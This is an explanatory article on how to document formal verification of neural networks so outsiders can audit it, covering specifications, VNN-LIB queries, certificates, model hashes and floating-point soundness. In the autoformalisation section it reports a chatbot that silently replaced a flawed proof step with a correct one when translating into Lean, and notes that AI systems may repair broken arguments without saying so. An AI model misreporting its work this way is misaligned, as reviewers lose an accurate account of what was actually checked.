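# Documenting the formal verification of AI systems so that others can audit it

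## What formal verification of AI systems proves, and what a reviewer needs to see

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system has a precisely specified property. Engineers have long applied it to computer chips, railway signalling and aircraft software. More recently, researchers have applied it to neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on numbers (parameters, or weights) learned in training rather than set by a programmer. A proof covers every input in a stated range, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. This makes proofs valuable where a rare failure would have serious consequences. But a proof of one property of one model, under particular assumptions, is easy to misread and can be advertised as "the system is verified". An outsider who wants to rely on the result needs a verification record, meaning the documents and files that state the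 result and let someone else check it.

Formal verification starts from a system and a formal specification, which states the property to be proved in a language with exact meaning. A verifier is a program that tries to prove the property or find a counterexample, a concrete input on which the property fails. For neural networks, the specification usually consists of a precondition P on the inputs and a postcondition Q on the outputs (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*). The verifier has to decide whether Q(f(x)) holds for every input x that satisfies P, where f is the network.

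### A network small enough to check by hand

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show the procedure. It comes from Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, a paper about a verifier of that name. The network takes three inputs, i1, i2 and i3, each anywhere between 0 and 1, and computes:

```
v1 = ReLU(i1 - i2)
v2 = ReLU(2*i2 + i3)
o  = v2 - v1
```

ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The claim is that the output o is always greater than -2.

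For the input (0, 1, 1), i1 - i2 is -1, so v1 is 0; 2*i2 + i3 is 3, so v2 is 3; and o is 3, well above -2. For (1, 0, 0), v1 is 1, v2 is 0 and o is -1. Both inputs pass, but the second output is four lower than the first, and these results don't rule out a third input with an even lower output. More tests would not settle the question, because the inputs form a continuum. Even if we count only the 32-bit numbers that a computer can store, each input has a little over a billion possible values. The three together have about 10^27 combinations, which would take some 38 billion years to test at a billion runs per second.

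A short argument can prove the claim instead. Since i1 is at most 1 and i2 is at least 0, their difference is at most 1, and so v1 is at most 1. A ReLU output is never negative, so v2 is at least 0. Hence o is at least -1 on the whole range, and the claim holds with a margin. Checking the eight corners of the input range would also have been enough for this network, because the lowest value of o on this range is at a corner. But knowing that requires a proof about the shape of the function, and larger networks rarely have such a convenient shape.

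### What a verifier's answer means

Verifiers search for inputs that violate a property. Given the query "is there an input in the range with o ≤ -2?", a verifier should return UNSAT (unsatisfiable), which means that no such input exists and the property holds. Isac and colleagues also give a query for an input with o ≤ 4, for which the answer is SAT (satisfiable), with (0, 1, 1) as the witness. Most people are confused at first that UNSAT is the desired result.

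A verifier can also return "unknown". A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it can prove every true property given enough time. Many fast methods are sound but incomplete. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example of how such methods lose information. Let x1 and x2 lie between -1 and 1. Adding their sum to their difference gives 2*x1, which lies between -2 and 2. A method that keeps only the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity finds that the sum and the difference each lie between -2 and 2. It ignores how the two depend on each other, so it gives the total a range of -4 to 4. If the claim is that the total stays below 3, the method returns "unknown", although the claim is true.

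Complete verifiers avoid this by splitting the problem into cases, such as one where a given ReLU is active and one where it outputs 0, and bounding each case separately. The number of cases can double with every neuron. For ReLU networks the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all of them. In practice, even a complete verifier runs into a time limit, and a timeout leaves it unknown whether the property holds.

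Anyone can check a SAT answer by running the network on the counterexample, but an UNSAT answer has no counterexample to run. Many verifiers calculate with rounded numbers, and even leading ones occasionally return wrong results, as Isac and colleagues point out. To make UNSAT answers checkable, some verifiers produce a certificate, a file that a separate program called a proof checker can use to check the result without repeating the search. PICID writes certificates, and there is one for the toy network.

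A certificate can shrink the trusted base, which is all the software, hardware and statements that must be right for the result to hold. Without a certificate, the trusted base includes all of the verifier's code. A certificate lets reviewers rely on a much smaller checker instead of the search code, but they must still trust the hardware, the specification and any step that the certificate leaves out.

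### Three activities with one name

"Formal verification of AI" can mean a proof about a neural network, a proof about the software around it, or a proof written by an AI system, and these support very different conclusions.

The field's oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, is a realistic example. It consists of 45 small networks that advise an aircraft how to avoid a collision, given five measurements such as the distance and speed of an intruder. Cordeiro and colleagues describe one of its properties, that the network does not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. A proof of such a property usually concerns the network as a mathematical function, but the program that runs on the aircraft may round differently. Some researchers state this limit, which helps a reader judge what the proof covers. Xie and Alanwar (2026), for example, write in *Interval Bound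 Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* that "sound" refers to the network in real arithmetic, not to a deployed network in 32-bit arithmetic.

A neural network relies on ordinary software to load the weights, do the arithmetic and pass on the output. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) examines GPU kernels written by language models. GPU kernels are small programs of the kind that carry out a network's calculations on graphics processors. Using Lean, a system for writing and machine-checking proofs, and VerCors, a program verifier, the study found kernels that pass conventional tests but compute the wrong result. Its proofs rest on explicit preconditions and treat functions such as the exponential as opaque, so they do not establish how accurately a processor computes those functions. Even a correct kernel does not ensure that the network's answers are good, because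 it only carries out the calculations the network specifies.

Proofs written by AI systems can be about anything, such as a theorem in algebra or a piece of code. The kernel study also belongs in this category, since AI agents did much of the proving. A small core program in Lean accepts or rejects a finished proof regardless of who wrote it, so a reviewer has to trust the checking and the statement being proved, but not the author.

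*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that two researchers at Stony Brook University built a neural-network verifier, vibecheck, with the coding agent Claude Code in about two months, and that it came second in this year's competition. If an AI-written verifier like this returns UNSAT without a certificate, all of its generated code is in the trusted base.

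### How large the verified networks are

VNN-COMP is the best yardstick for scale. In 2026 thirteen tools competed on up to 3,618 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track. Its results on four of the benchmarks give an idea of the range:

| Networks | Parameters | Instances | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
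|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft advice) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGGNet16 is about 1,800 times the size of the larger vision transformer, but α,β-CROWN proved every property it was given for that network, though some of those properties allow only a single pixel to change. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, contain more kinds of nonlinear operation, and these are harder to bound tightly. The benchmark's designers also removed the instances that a basic method could easily prove, so the score of 123 out of 200 covers only the harder ones.

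A tool called ACT reported all 200 vision-transformer properties as proved, and no counterexample contradicted it. This may be a real advance, but the benchmark's designers had removed most instances with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose an unsound verifier. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere in the main track. A certificate for each of the 200 answers would let a reviewer check whether its proofs are valid.

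Time and memory limit what can be verified. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, given 1,000 seconds per property, ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 properties of six image classifiers trained to make proofs easier. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured a peak of about 27 gigabytes of graphics memory for bounding one very wide two-layer network. Splitting the work between two processors halved the load on each, but made the bounds much looser on deeper networks.

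Language models are even harder to verify, and recent attempts use GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to certify that the model's next token (a word or piece of a word) stays the same under very small changes to the numbers that represent the input text. This succeeded for 40% of 50 samples at a radius of 0.002. The method widens its bounds by a safety multiplier, which was 2.0 for this result. A multiplier of 1.5 certified 54%, but some results were unsound. With 2.0, 450 checks found no unsound results. That is reassuring, but it is evidence from testing, so the record should list the multiplier as an assumption.

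In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) analyze GPT-2 one layer at a time because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". They prove limits on how far a simpler stand-in network, of the kind researchers use to interpret a model, can differ from the part of the model it represents. They also found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of cases. The robustness one would like to prove is therefore false for many inputs, and for those a better verifier would only return a counterexample.

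The number of possible inputs is another obstacle. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which makes about 10^47 sequences of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a sound verifier which treats the model as a black box may, in the worst case, have to query every sequence. A verifier can avoid this by working with a set of inputs that has enough structure to reason about as a whole. Xie and Alanwar do so for small recurrent models, with guarantees that cover any number of repetitions of a passage of text, even when each copy is perturbed differently. For larger transformers, Ladner and colleagues cite ZonoGPT (2026), in which Duong, Le and Nguyen work towards an abstract domain (a way of representing whole sets of values at once) for large GPT models.

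The largest open-weight language models have around a trillion parameters, about eight thousand times as many as this version of GPT-2. If a company says that a product built on a frontier model is formally verified, the proof probably covers only a component. For example, in one of the competition's benchmarks, a large language model turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters uses them to decide things such as whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The verifiers check only the small network, so the proof doesn't cover whether the large model gives similar numbers to sentences with similar meanings.

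### What an outside reviewer asks

Many developers already publish model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. A model card is a short document that describes a model's intended uses and reports its measured behaviour. A card for one of the competition's vision transformers would report that it classifies 62.21% of its test images correctly. A verification record would instead state that, for a particular image, no change of up to 1/255 of the brightness range in each pixel alters the network's answer. Neither document can replace the other. For example, a classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust, and only its measured accuracy would show that it is useless.

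A reviewer reading a verification record needs to know what was proved, about which system, under which assumptions, by what method, and how to check the result.

For the toy network, the property is that o stays above -2 for all inputs between 0 and 1, which is a much narrower claim than "the output is safe". The system is the network with exactly the weights given above. If retraining doubled the weight on v1 in the last line, the input (1, 0, 0) would give -2 and the claim would be false. The proof also assumes that the inputs stay between 0 and 1. If a faulty sensor sent i1 = 2, with the other two inputs at 0, the output would again be -2, but the proof would still be correct because it doesn't cover that input. The method was a three-sentence bounding argument, which a reader can check in a minute.

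Nobody can do that for VGGNet16. The reviewer has to either rerun the verifier and trust it, or obtain a certificate. The organisers of VNN-COMP still describe requiring proofs for UNSAT answers as a longer-term goal.

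## Stating the claim in plain language and as a formal property

People rely on claims such as "the car will not hit the vehicle in front", but a verifier can only check a formal property, which is a statement about numbers. A system requirement connects the two by stating what some part of the system has to do for the claim to hold. A verification record should include the claim, the requirement and the formal property. It should also give the reasons for thinking that the requirement follows from the property and the claim from the requirement, which a neural-network verifier doesn't check.

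### From a safety claim to a formal property

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) gives the example of a neural network that controls a car's acceleration and braking as it follows another car driving at constant speed. The safety claim is that the gap between the cars stays above zero. If the brakes slow the car by B metres per second every second, a car closing the gap at speed v gets v²/2B metres closer before it matches the other car's speed. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, with B = 5, that distance is 10 metres, so a car that starts braking 12 metres behind ends up 2 metres behind, and one that starts 9 metres behind crashes. The system requirement is that the controller brakes with strength B or more whenever the gap is larger than v²/2B.

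Other code scales the network's inputs to numbers between -1 and 1, and the formal property is about those scaled numbers. Suppose the proof assumes that -1 means 0 metres and 1 means 200 metres, so a gap of 12 metres becomes -0.88. If the car's software uses a scale from 0 to 400 metres instead, 12 metres becomes -0.94, which in the proof means 6 metres. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the property applies only to gaps of at least 10 metres, so it places no condition on what the network does in this case. The car could then crash even though the proof is correct.

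Komendantskaya splits the full argument into three lemmas. The first is that the network has the formal property. The second is that any network with this property meets the system requirement once the scaling code is attached. The third is that any controller meeting the requirement keeps the car safe. A neural-network verifier proves only the first lemma. The third needs a proof about motion, usually in a different tool, and depends on the front car keeping a constant speed.

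Recording the reasons also helps when conditions change. If a wet road halves B to 2.5, the car needs 20 metres instead of 10, and someone has to prove a new property. A record that contained only bounds on scaled numbers would not show that the road surface matters.

Writing the requirement in plain language can also show that it is strange. This requirement makes the car brake at every distance above the threshold, even 500 metres, so a car that always brakes would satisfy it. That is harmless in a teaching example, but a customer who read "proved safe" would want to know about it.

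### The toy network's claim as a query

VNN-LIB is the standard language for writing properties of neural networks. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, set out its new version. In that version, the claim that the toy network's output is always greater than -2 looks like this:

```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)

(declare-network toy
  (declare-input  X real [1,3])
  (declare-output Y real [1,1]))

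(assert (and (>= X[0,0] 0.0) (<= X[0,0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,1] 0.0) (<= X[0,1] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,2] 0.0) (<= X[0,2] 1.0)))
(assert (<= Y[0,0] -2.0))
```

X holds the three inputs i1, i2 and i3, and Y holds the output o. Three assertions keep the inputs between 0 and 1, and the last requires an output of -2 or less, which is the opposite of the claim.

A VNN-LIB query is satisfiable if some input makes all its assertions true at once. The assertions encode the precondition P(x) and the negated postcondition, not Q(f(x)), so UNSAT means that the claim holds.

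The negation is easy to get wrong. Someone who wrote the claim itself in the last line, `(> Y[0,0] -2.0)`, would get SAT, perhaps with the input (0, 1, 1), where the claim holds. A subtler mistake is to write `<` instead of `<=`. UNSAT would then prove only that the output is at least -2. This makes no difference for the toy network, because its lowest output is -1. But if retraining doubled the weight on v1, the lowest output would be exactly -2, and the query with `<` would return UNSAT even though the claim was false.

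### What VNN-LIB 1.0 left undefined

Many verifiers use version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, including in VNN-COMP, but that version never defined the language's grammar. Roy and colleagues explain that developers filled the gap in different ways, so their tools accepted incompatible variants. Version 1.0 also lacked a formal semantics, meaning a rule that turns each query into one exact mathematical problem. Without one, nobody can prove that a verifier answers the query it was given, and there is no agreed statement for a certificate to certify.

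Version 1.0 had no types either. A query couldn't state whether its numbers were exact real numbers or the rounded ones that computers use.

Version 2.0 has a grammar, a type system and a semantics. Roy and colleagues formalised all three in Agda, a proof assistant, to check that they fit together. They define the semantics relative to a description of the network format, because ONNX, the usual file format for networks, has no formal semantics. The record must therefore also state the ONNX version.

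By writing `real` in the toy query, the author explicitly allows the verifier to treat the network as a function on real numbers, and acknowledges that the result may not hold for the network as executed. An author who wants a result about 32-bit arithmetic writes `float32` instead. Stating the number type in the query lets reviewers see a limit that used to be implicit, though it doesn't make any verifier more accurate.

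Version 2.0 also allows several networks in one query. This helps with claims that compare two runs of the same network, such as the claim that raising i3 never lowers the toy network's output. Version 1.0 allowed only one network with one input and one output, so people merged copies of the network into a larger file and verified that instead of the file they deployed. In version 2.0, the author declares a second network as `equal-to` the first and compares the outputs. A related keyword, `isomorphic-to`, covers two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a model before and after retraining.

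The type system checks that the toy network takes three numbers, but not which of them is i1, so it can't catch every mismatch. Swapping two inputs in the query would do no harm for the toy network, since all three have the same range, but it could make the proof worthless for a network whose inputs are a distance, some angles and some speeds. The record should list the meaning, unit and scaling of every input and output next to the query.

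### Statements that are wrong or too weak

A false statement is often the less dangerous mistake, because nobody can prove it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line attempt at stating Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. The real theorem is about positive numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles the definition because it is well-formed, but it would reject every attempted proof.

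When the formal statement is true but weaker than the claim, there is no such warning. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with such code and estimates that in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did. One of the papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Someone who read "comes with a Lean proof" would probably assume that Lean had checked the conjecture. A record can prevent this by naming the exact Lean theorem that supports each claim.

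Even reading a formal statement can be a lot of work. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated Lean code, of which around 5,600 contain the relevant definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, a set of exceptional cases on the list. He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence against some errors, because if a definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and the proof would have failed. But a definition that let in too many groups would make the theorem easier to prove, so the proof is little evidence against that error.

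A formal statement can also match its official source but miss the question people care about. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning that the speed becomes infinite at some point. Proving any one of four statements would settle the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problem on these equations. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* states them in Lean. OpenAI's result fits option C, which allows an external force on the fluid. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that most experts had the problem without a force in mind, and that three mathematicians have since shown that OpenAI's blow-up disappears when the force is removed. The theorem is correct and appears to meet the prize's wording, but that wording, from 2000,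 doesn't match what mathematicians wanted to know. The same problem can arise when engineers prove that a product meets an old system requirement without checking whether the requirement still expresses the safety claim.

### A proof about a component and a claim about the system

The claim people care about for ACAS Xu is that the aircraft don't collide, but researchers usually prove properties of the advice a single network gives at a single moment. In English, the "clear of conflict" property seems to cover any intruder directly ahead and approaching. The formal version in *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) covers only distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, with the two aircraft flying almost head-on at no less than 980 and 960 feet per second. They would meet in under a second. The property is a sensible check on the network, but advice given that late can hardly prevent a collision.

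Even a much wider property would leave out most of the system. After the aircraft turns, the system computes new advice from the new geometry, choosing among the 45 networks partly by the advice it gave last. Whether the aircraft collide depends on the whole sequence of advice and turns. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analyses this closed loop and reports collisions even under assumptions that favour safety, including perfect sensors, immediate obedience to the advice and an intruder that flies straight. The paper concerns research networks that compress the tables of an early prototype, so it doesn't show that the equipment on aircraft today is unsafe.

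The earlier proofs about single networks remain correct. In Komendantskaya's terms, they are examples of the first lemma, and nobody had proved the last. A record for such a system should state whether a proof of the last lemma exists. If none does, the record should limit its claim to the network's advice.

### Whether the written argument has to match

Autoformalisation, the use of AI to translate mathematics from ordinary language into a formal language such as Lean, has become easy. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, describes formalising a 145-page research paper of his in about 36 hours. The result was 270,000 lines of code. Few people will read that much code to check whether it follows the paper.

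Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that a chatbot's translation of a proof into Lean often doesn't preserve the original argument. One of their examples is the theorem that x³ - x² - x + 1 is never negative when x is at least -1. They gave a chatbot a wrong proof, which factors the expression as (x - 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The chatbot used the correct factorisation, (x - 1)²(x + 1), without being asked to, so Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true, but the original argument is still wrong.

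They found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier-Stokes work. One lemma in the written paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method. OpenAI had described the code as a formalisation of the paper's results, so a reader could easily assume that it covered every lemma.

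Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the blow-up theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. The two proofs differ in intermediate steps, and a formal proof may reach its conclusion by any valid route. But these differences are a reason not to cite the written lemma as machine-checked, and not to treat the Lean code as a substitute for refereeing the paper.

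Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, suggests a popular use of formalisation, in which a mathematician who is unsure of a proof formalises it to see whether the argument breaks. This works if the mathematician follows the argument closely, but an AI system that aims only for code that compiles may repair the break without mentioning it.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can decide, for every text, whether a faithful translation exists. They show that this is harder than the halting problem, the classic example of a problem no program can solve in every case. This rules out a perfect general translator, but a reviewer only has to check one statement, which is often feasible.

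A formal definition can compile even when the thing it is meant to describe doesn't exist. For example, a text might define n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution. If the equation has a solution for every number, n doesn't exist. But Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so the code compiles and Lean accepts proofs about an n that the text never defined. A reviewer should check whether the thing each such definition describes exists.

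If the claim is only that software has a certain property, the formal statement has to match the claim, and any valid proof will do. But if the written argument is also part of the evidence, for instance because engineers use its intermediate bounds elsewhere, someone has to check it separately. The record should state which parts of the written argument Lean has checked.

### What to record about the review of a specification

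The record should name the people who compared the formal property with the claim and describe what they know about the system and the formal language. It should also state which version of the files they read, and whether they read the definitions that the property depends on or only the final statement.

If an AI system did the comparison, the record should make that clear. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. According to Bastounis and colleagues, it had relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Lean users soon disputed the result. One examined a book for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements and could not find an accurate formalisation. AI reviewers can still help find errors. Bastounis and colleagues described their concerns about two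 passages of the Navier-Stokes proof to a chatbot, which located the differences in the paper and the code in a little over three minutes each. But an AI reviewer's report that it found no mismatch is much weaker evidence than a mismatch that a person can confirm.

Tests on cases with known answers are cheap, and the record should include them with their results. For the toy network, three small changes would catch several of the mistakes described above:

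| Change | Expected answer | Error it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the assertion about the output | SAT | No input satisfies the conditions |
| Replace -2 with -0.5 | SAT, for example at (1, 0, 0) | Wrong sign or wrong network file |
| Double the weight on v1 | SAT, at (1, 0, 0) | `<` in place of `<=` |

In the last test the output is exactly -2, so a verifier that rounds could return the wrong result. It is safer to run the altered network on (1, 0, 0) and check by hand whether the assertions count the output as a violation.

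Removing the output assertion tests whether the property is trivially true. If someone had swapped the bounds on i1, so that it had to be at least 1 and at most 0, no input would qualify and the verifier would return UNSAT for any network. A range can also be non-empty but far too small. Roy and colleagues print a sample query in version 1.0 in which every input is at least 0.0 and at most 0.0, so the range contains a single point. That is fine for showing the syntax, but in a real record the proof would cover no more than one test does. A reviewer can guard against this by listing a few inputs that matter in practice and checking that the range includes them.

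Lean statements need the same kind of test. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a collection of formal statements of the prize problems, has a draft statement about quantum theory that contained a contradictory condition until the maintainers fixed it in September 2026. No theory could satisfy that condition, so anything proved about "every such theory" would have been trivially true. The maintainers warn alongside the statements that a two-dimensional toy model can still satisfy the existence statement, so someone could prove it without solving the physics problem. They invite replacements, and readers can learn of the defect before relying on a proof.

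## Identifying the model, its arithmetic and the machine it runs on

The statement "the model was verified" doesn't specify which version of the model was verified. A developer usually trains a network in one program, exports it to a file, gives that file to a verifier, and may later convert it again for the machine that will run it. Any of these steps can change the numbers the network computes. A proof about the exported file applies to the product only if the record identifies that file, lists what happened to it afterwards, and describes the deployment environment (the hardware, libraries, number format and order of operations used to run the model).

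For the toy network, this part of the record might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Verified file | toy.onnx, with its SHA-256 hash |
| Operator set | 25 |
| Arithmetic assumed in the proof | Real numbers |
| Changes after the proof | Weights rounded to 8 bits |
| Deployed file | toy-int8.onnx, with its SHA-256 hash |
| Runtime | ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, one thread, batch size 1 |
| Hardware | Exact processor model |

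The rounded weights should worry a reviewer, because they mean that the proof is about a file the product doesn't contain.

### What a hash and a signature establish

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If a reviewer's copy has the hash given in the record, it is the same file, byte for byte. Files with different hashes can still contain networks that behave identically, because exporting a network again can rename its parts, which changes the hash but not the outputs.

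The record has to link the model file's hash to the property, because a VNN-LIB 2.0 query doesn't refer to a particular file. Roy and colleagues designed it this way so that nobody has to rewrite a query after re-exporting a model. The person running the verifier supplies the file, and without a hash nobody can later tell which file it was.

A hash doesn't show who published the file. An attacker who can replace a model on a website can probably also replace the hash beside it. A digital signature shows that someone with a particular private key approved the file. Signing only the weights is not enough, because replacing a language model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, would change its answers without changing the weights. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a format in which a single signature covers a list of the hashes of every file in a bundle, such as the weights,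 the configuration and the tokenizer. A developer could also include the VNN-LIB query in the bundle.

A signature is only useful if the reviewer knows whose key it is. For example, OpenSSF's signing tool accepts self-signed certificates, which anyone can make in any name. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a stronger option, in which a certificate authority vouches for the signer's identity and a public log records the signature. Even then, the signature doesn't show that the signer verified anything.

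Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, also points out that signing a model's files does not cover the outputs a service produces. A customer who uses a model over the internet can't tell from a signature whether the provider ran the verified model or a cheaper one.

### Operator sets, conversion and quantisation

An ONNX file describes a network as a graph of operators, such as matrix multiplication or ReLU, and declares which version of the operator set it uses. The version can change the result, as it does for Softmax, which turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. *Softmax*, a side-by-side comparison of two versions of the operator, shows that operator set 11 normalised by default over all dimensions after the first. ONNX's current *Softmax* documentation gives the default as the last dimension only. Given one item with two rows of two zeros,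 the old default turns each zero into 0.25 and the new one turns it into 0.5.

Declaring the right version doesn't guarantee the right calculation either. ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for running ONNX models, had a component that handled the older Softmax incorrectly until the code change *Correct behavior of Softmax* fixed it.

ONNX's versioning rules require a new version number when an operator's meaning changes, but not when an ambiguous definition is clarified to match common practice. The ONNX release is therefore worth recording as well as the operator set.

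Tools often lag behind the ONNX standard, so developers have to convert models. ONNX's *API Reference* lists operator set 28 as current. According to NVIDIA's *ONNX Opset Guide*, version 11 of TensorRT, the company's software for running networks on its GPUs, accepts operator sets only up to 25. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) describes a verification platform that supports part of operator set 13. A developer with a new model might convert it one way for the verifier and another way for the product. The record then needs the hashes of both files, the name and version of the converter, and a reason to believe that the two files compute the same function. If the verifier can read the converted file that will go into the product, it is simpler to verify that file.

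Quantisation is a more drastic conversion, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. Suppose a developer stores the weights in the toy network's first layer as whole numbers from -127 to 127, with 127 standing for the largest weight, 2. A weight of 1 scales to 63.5, which rounds to 64 and stands for about 1.008. For the input (1, 0, 0), the output is now about -1.008 instead of -1. It is still true that o is always greater than -2, but no longer true that o is never below -1. The developer has to verify the quantised network or prove a limit on how far it can differ from the original.

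### Why the same weights can give different answers

Computers store most network weights as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision, the common 32-bit format, has 24 significant binary digits. It can store 2^24 (16,777,216), but the next number it can store is 16,777,218. Under the usual rounding, adding 1 to 2^24 therefore gives 2^24 again, so computing 2^24 + 1 - 2^24 from left to right gives 0. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. In double precision, the 64-bit format, both orders give 1.

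A single neuron may add up thousands of products, and the software sets the order of addition to suit the machine. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) lists memory size, the machine-learning framework and the batch size (the number of inputs processed together) among the factors that affect the order. The order can even vary between runs on the same machine.

Different chips can also give different results for the same calculation. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) multiplied the list (65504, 1, -65504, 1) by the list (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001), entry by entry, and added up the results in 16-bit arithmetic on each of two NVIDIA GPUs. The exact answer is 0.002. The A100 gave 0.0020 and the L40S gave 0.

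Such differences are usually harmless, but they can make a proved property false. The SoftSign function, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x increases. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that its computed value can decrease in single precision. When x goes from 15 to about 15.000003, the result drops from 0.9375 to 0.93749994 because the computer rounds the denominator up.

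*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four levels of detail for recording a model. The first gives only the mathematical formulas. The second adds the number formats and what happens when a result is too large for them. The third also specifies the order of every addition and multiplication, and how the program approximates functions such as the exponential. The fourth adds the hardware, the rounding mode and the compiler, which can change a result by keeping an intermediate value at higher precision. A proof over the real numbers needs only the formulas, but reproducing every bit of an output requires all four levels.

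### Bounding the ideal network or the deployed one

Szász and colleagues model the ideal network and the deployed network as different mathematical objects. The ideal network f computes with real numbers and gives one output f(x) for each input x. The deployed network's output also depends on its environment E. If the order of operations can vary, a single input x has a set of possible outputs r(x, E). Verifiers usually prove something like f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in a range. A user of the deployed network needs every number in r(x, E) to be at least 0, for every x in that range that the machine can represent. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its proofs hold for the ideal network, and practically sound if they hold for the deployed one.

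Many verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations but not in the network's. A common method is interval arithmetic, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In single precision, a verifier that works through 2^24 + 1 - 2^24 from left to right puts the first sum between 2^24 and 2^24 + 2, and the result between 0 and 2. A verifier that subtracts first gets exactly 1. This is correct for a network run in exact arithmetic, but a computer that adds first in single precision outputs 0, which is outside the second verifier's bounds.

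Szász and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. For any environment that allows every order of summation and uses standard floating-point arithmetic with a fixed rounding mode, there is some input, and some order for the verifier to follow, for which the interval bounds exclude an output that the environment can produce. The proof needs only a sum of constants, so it applies to networks, which contain sums. More elaborate methods of tracking bounds have the same problem. Adding the numbers in decreasing order doesn't solve it, because that doesn't always give the lowest possible total. They suspect that finding the order that gives the lowest total is NP-hard.

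They also show that the bounds hold for the deployed network if the environment always uses the same order and the verifier calculates its intervals in that order, with the same precision and rounding.

To test existing tools, Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or order of the arithmetic. They ran eight verifiers: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. All eight missed the dependence on precision and failed the hardest of three tests involving order, though they all passed the easiest. The order of operations didn't trigger the hardest case in any environment the researchers tried, so that failure is more theoretical than the failure on precision. But β-CROWN is part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won this year's competition, so naming a leading tool in the record isn't enough to dismiss the problem.

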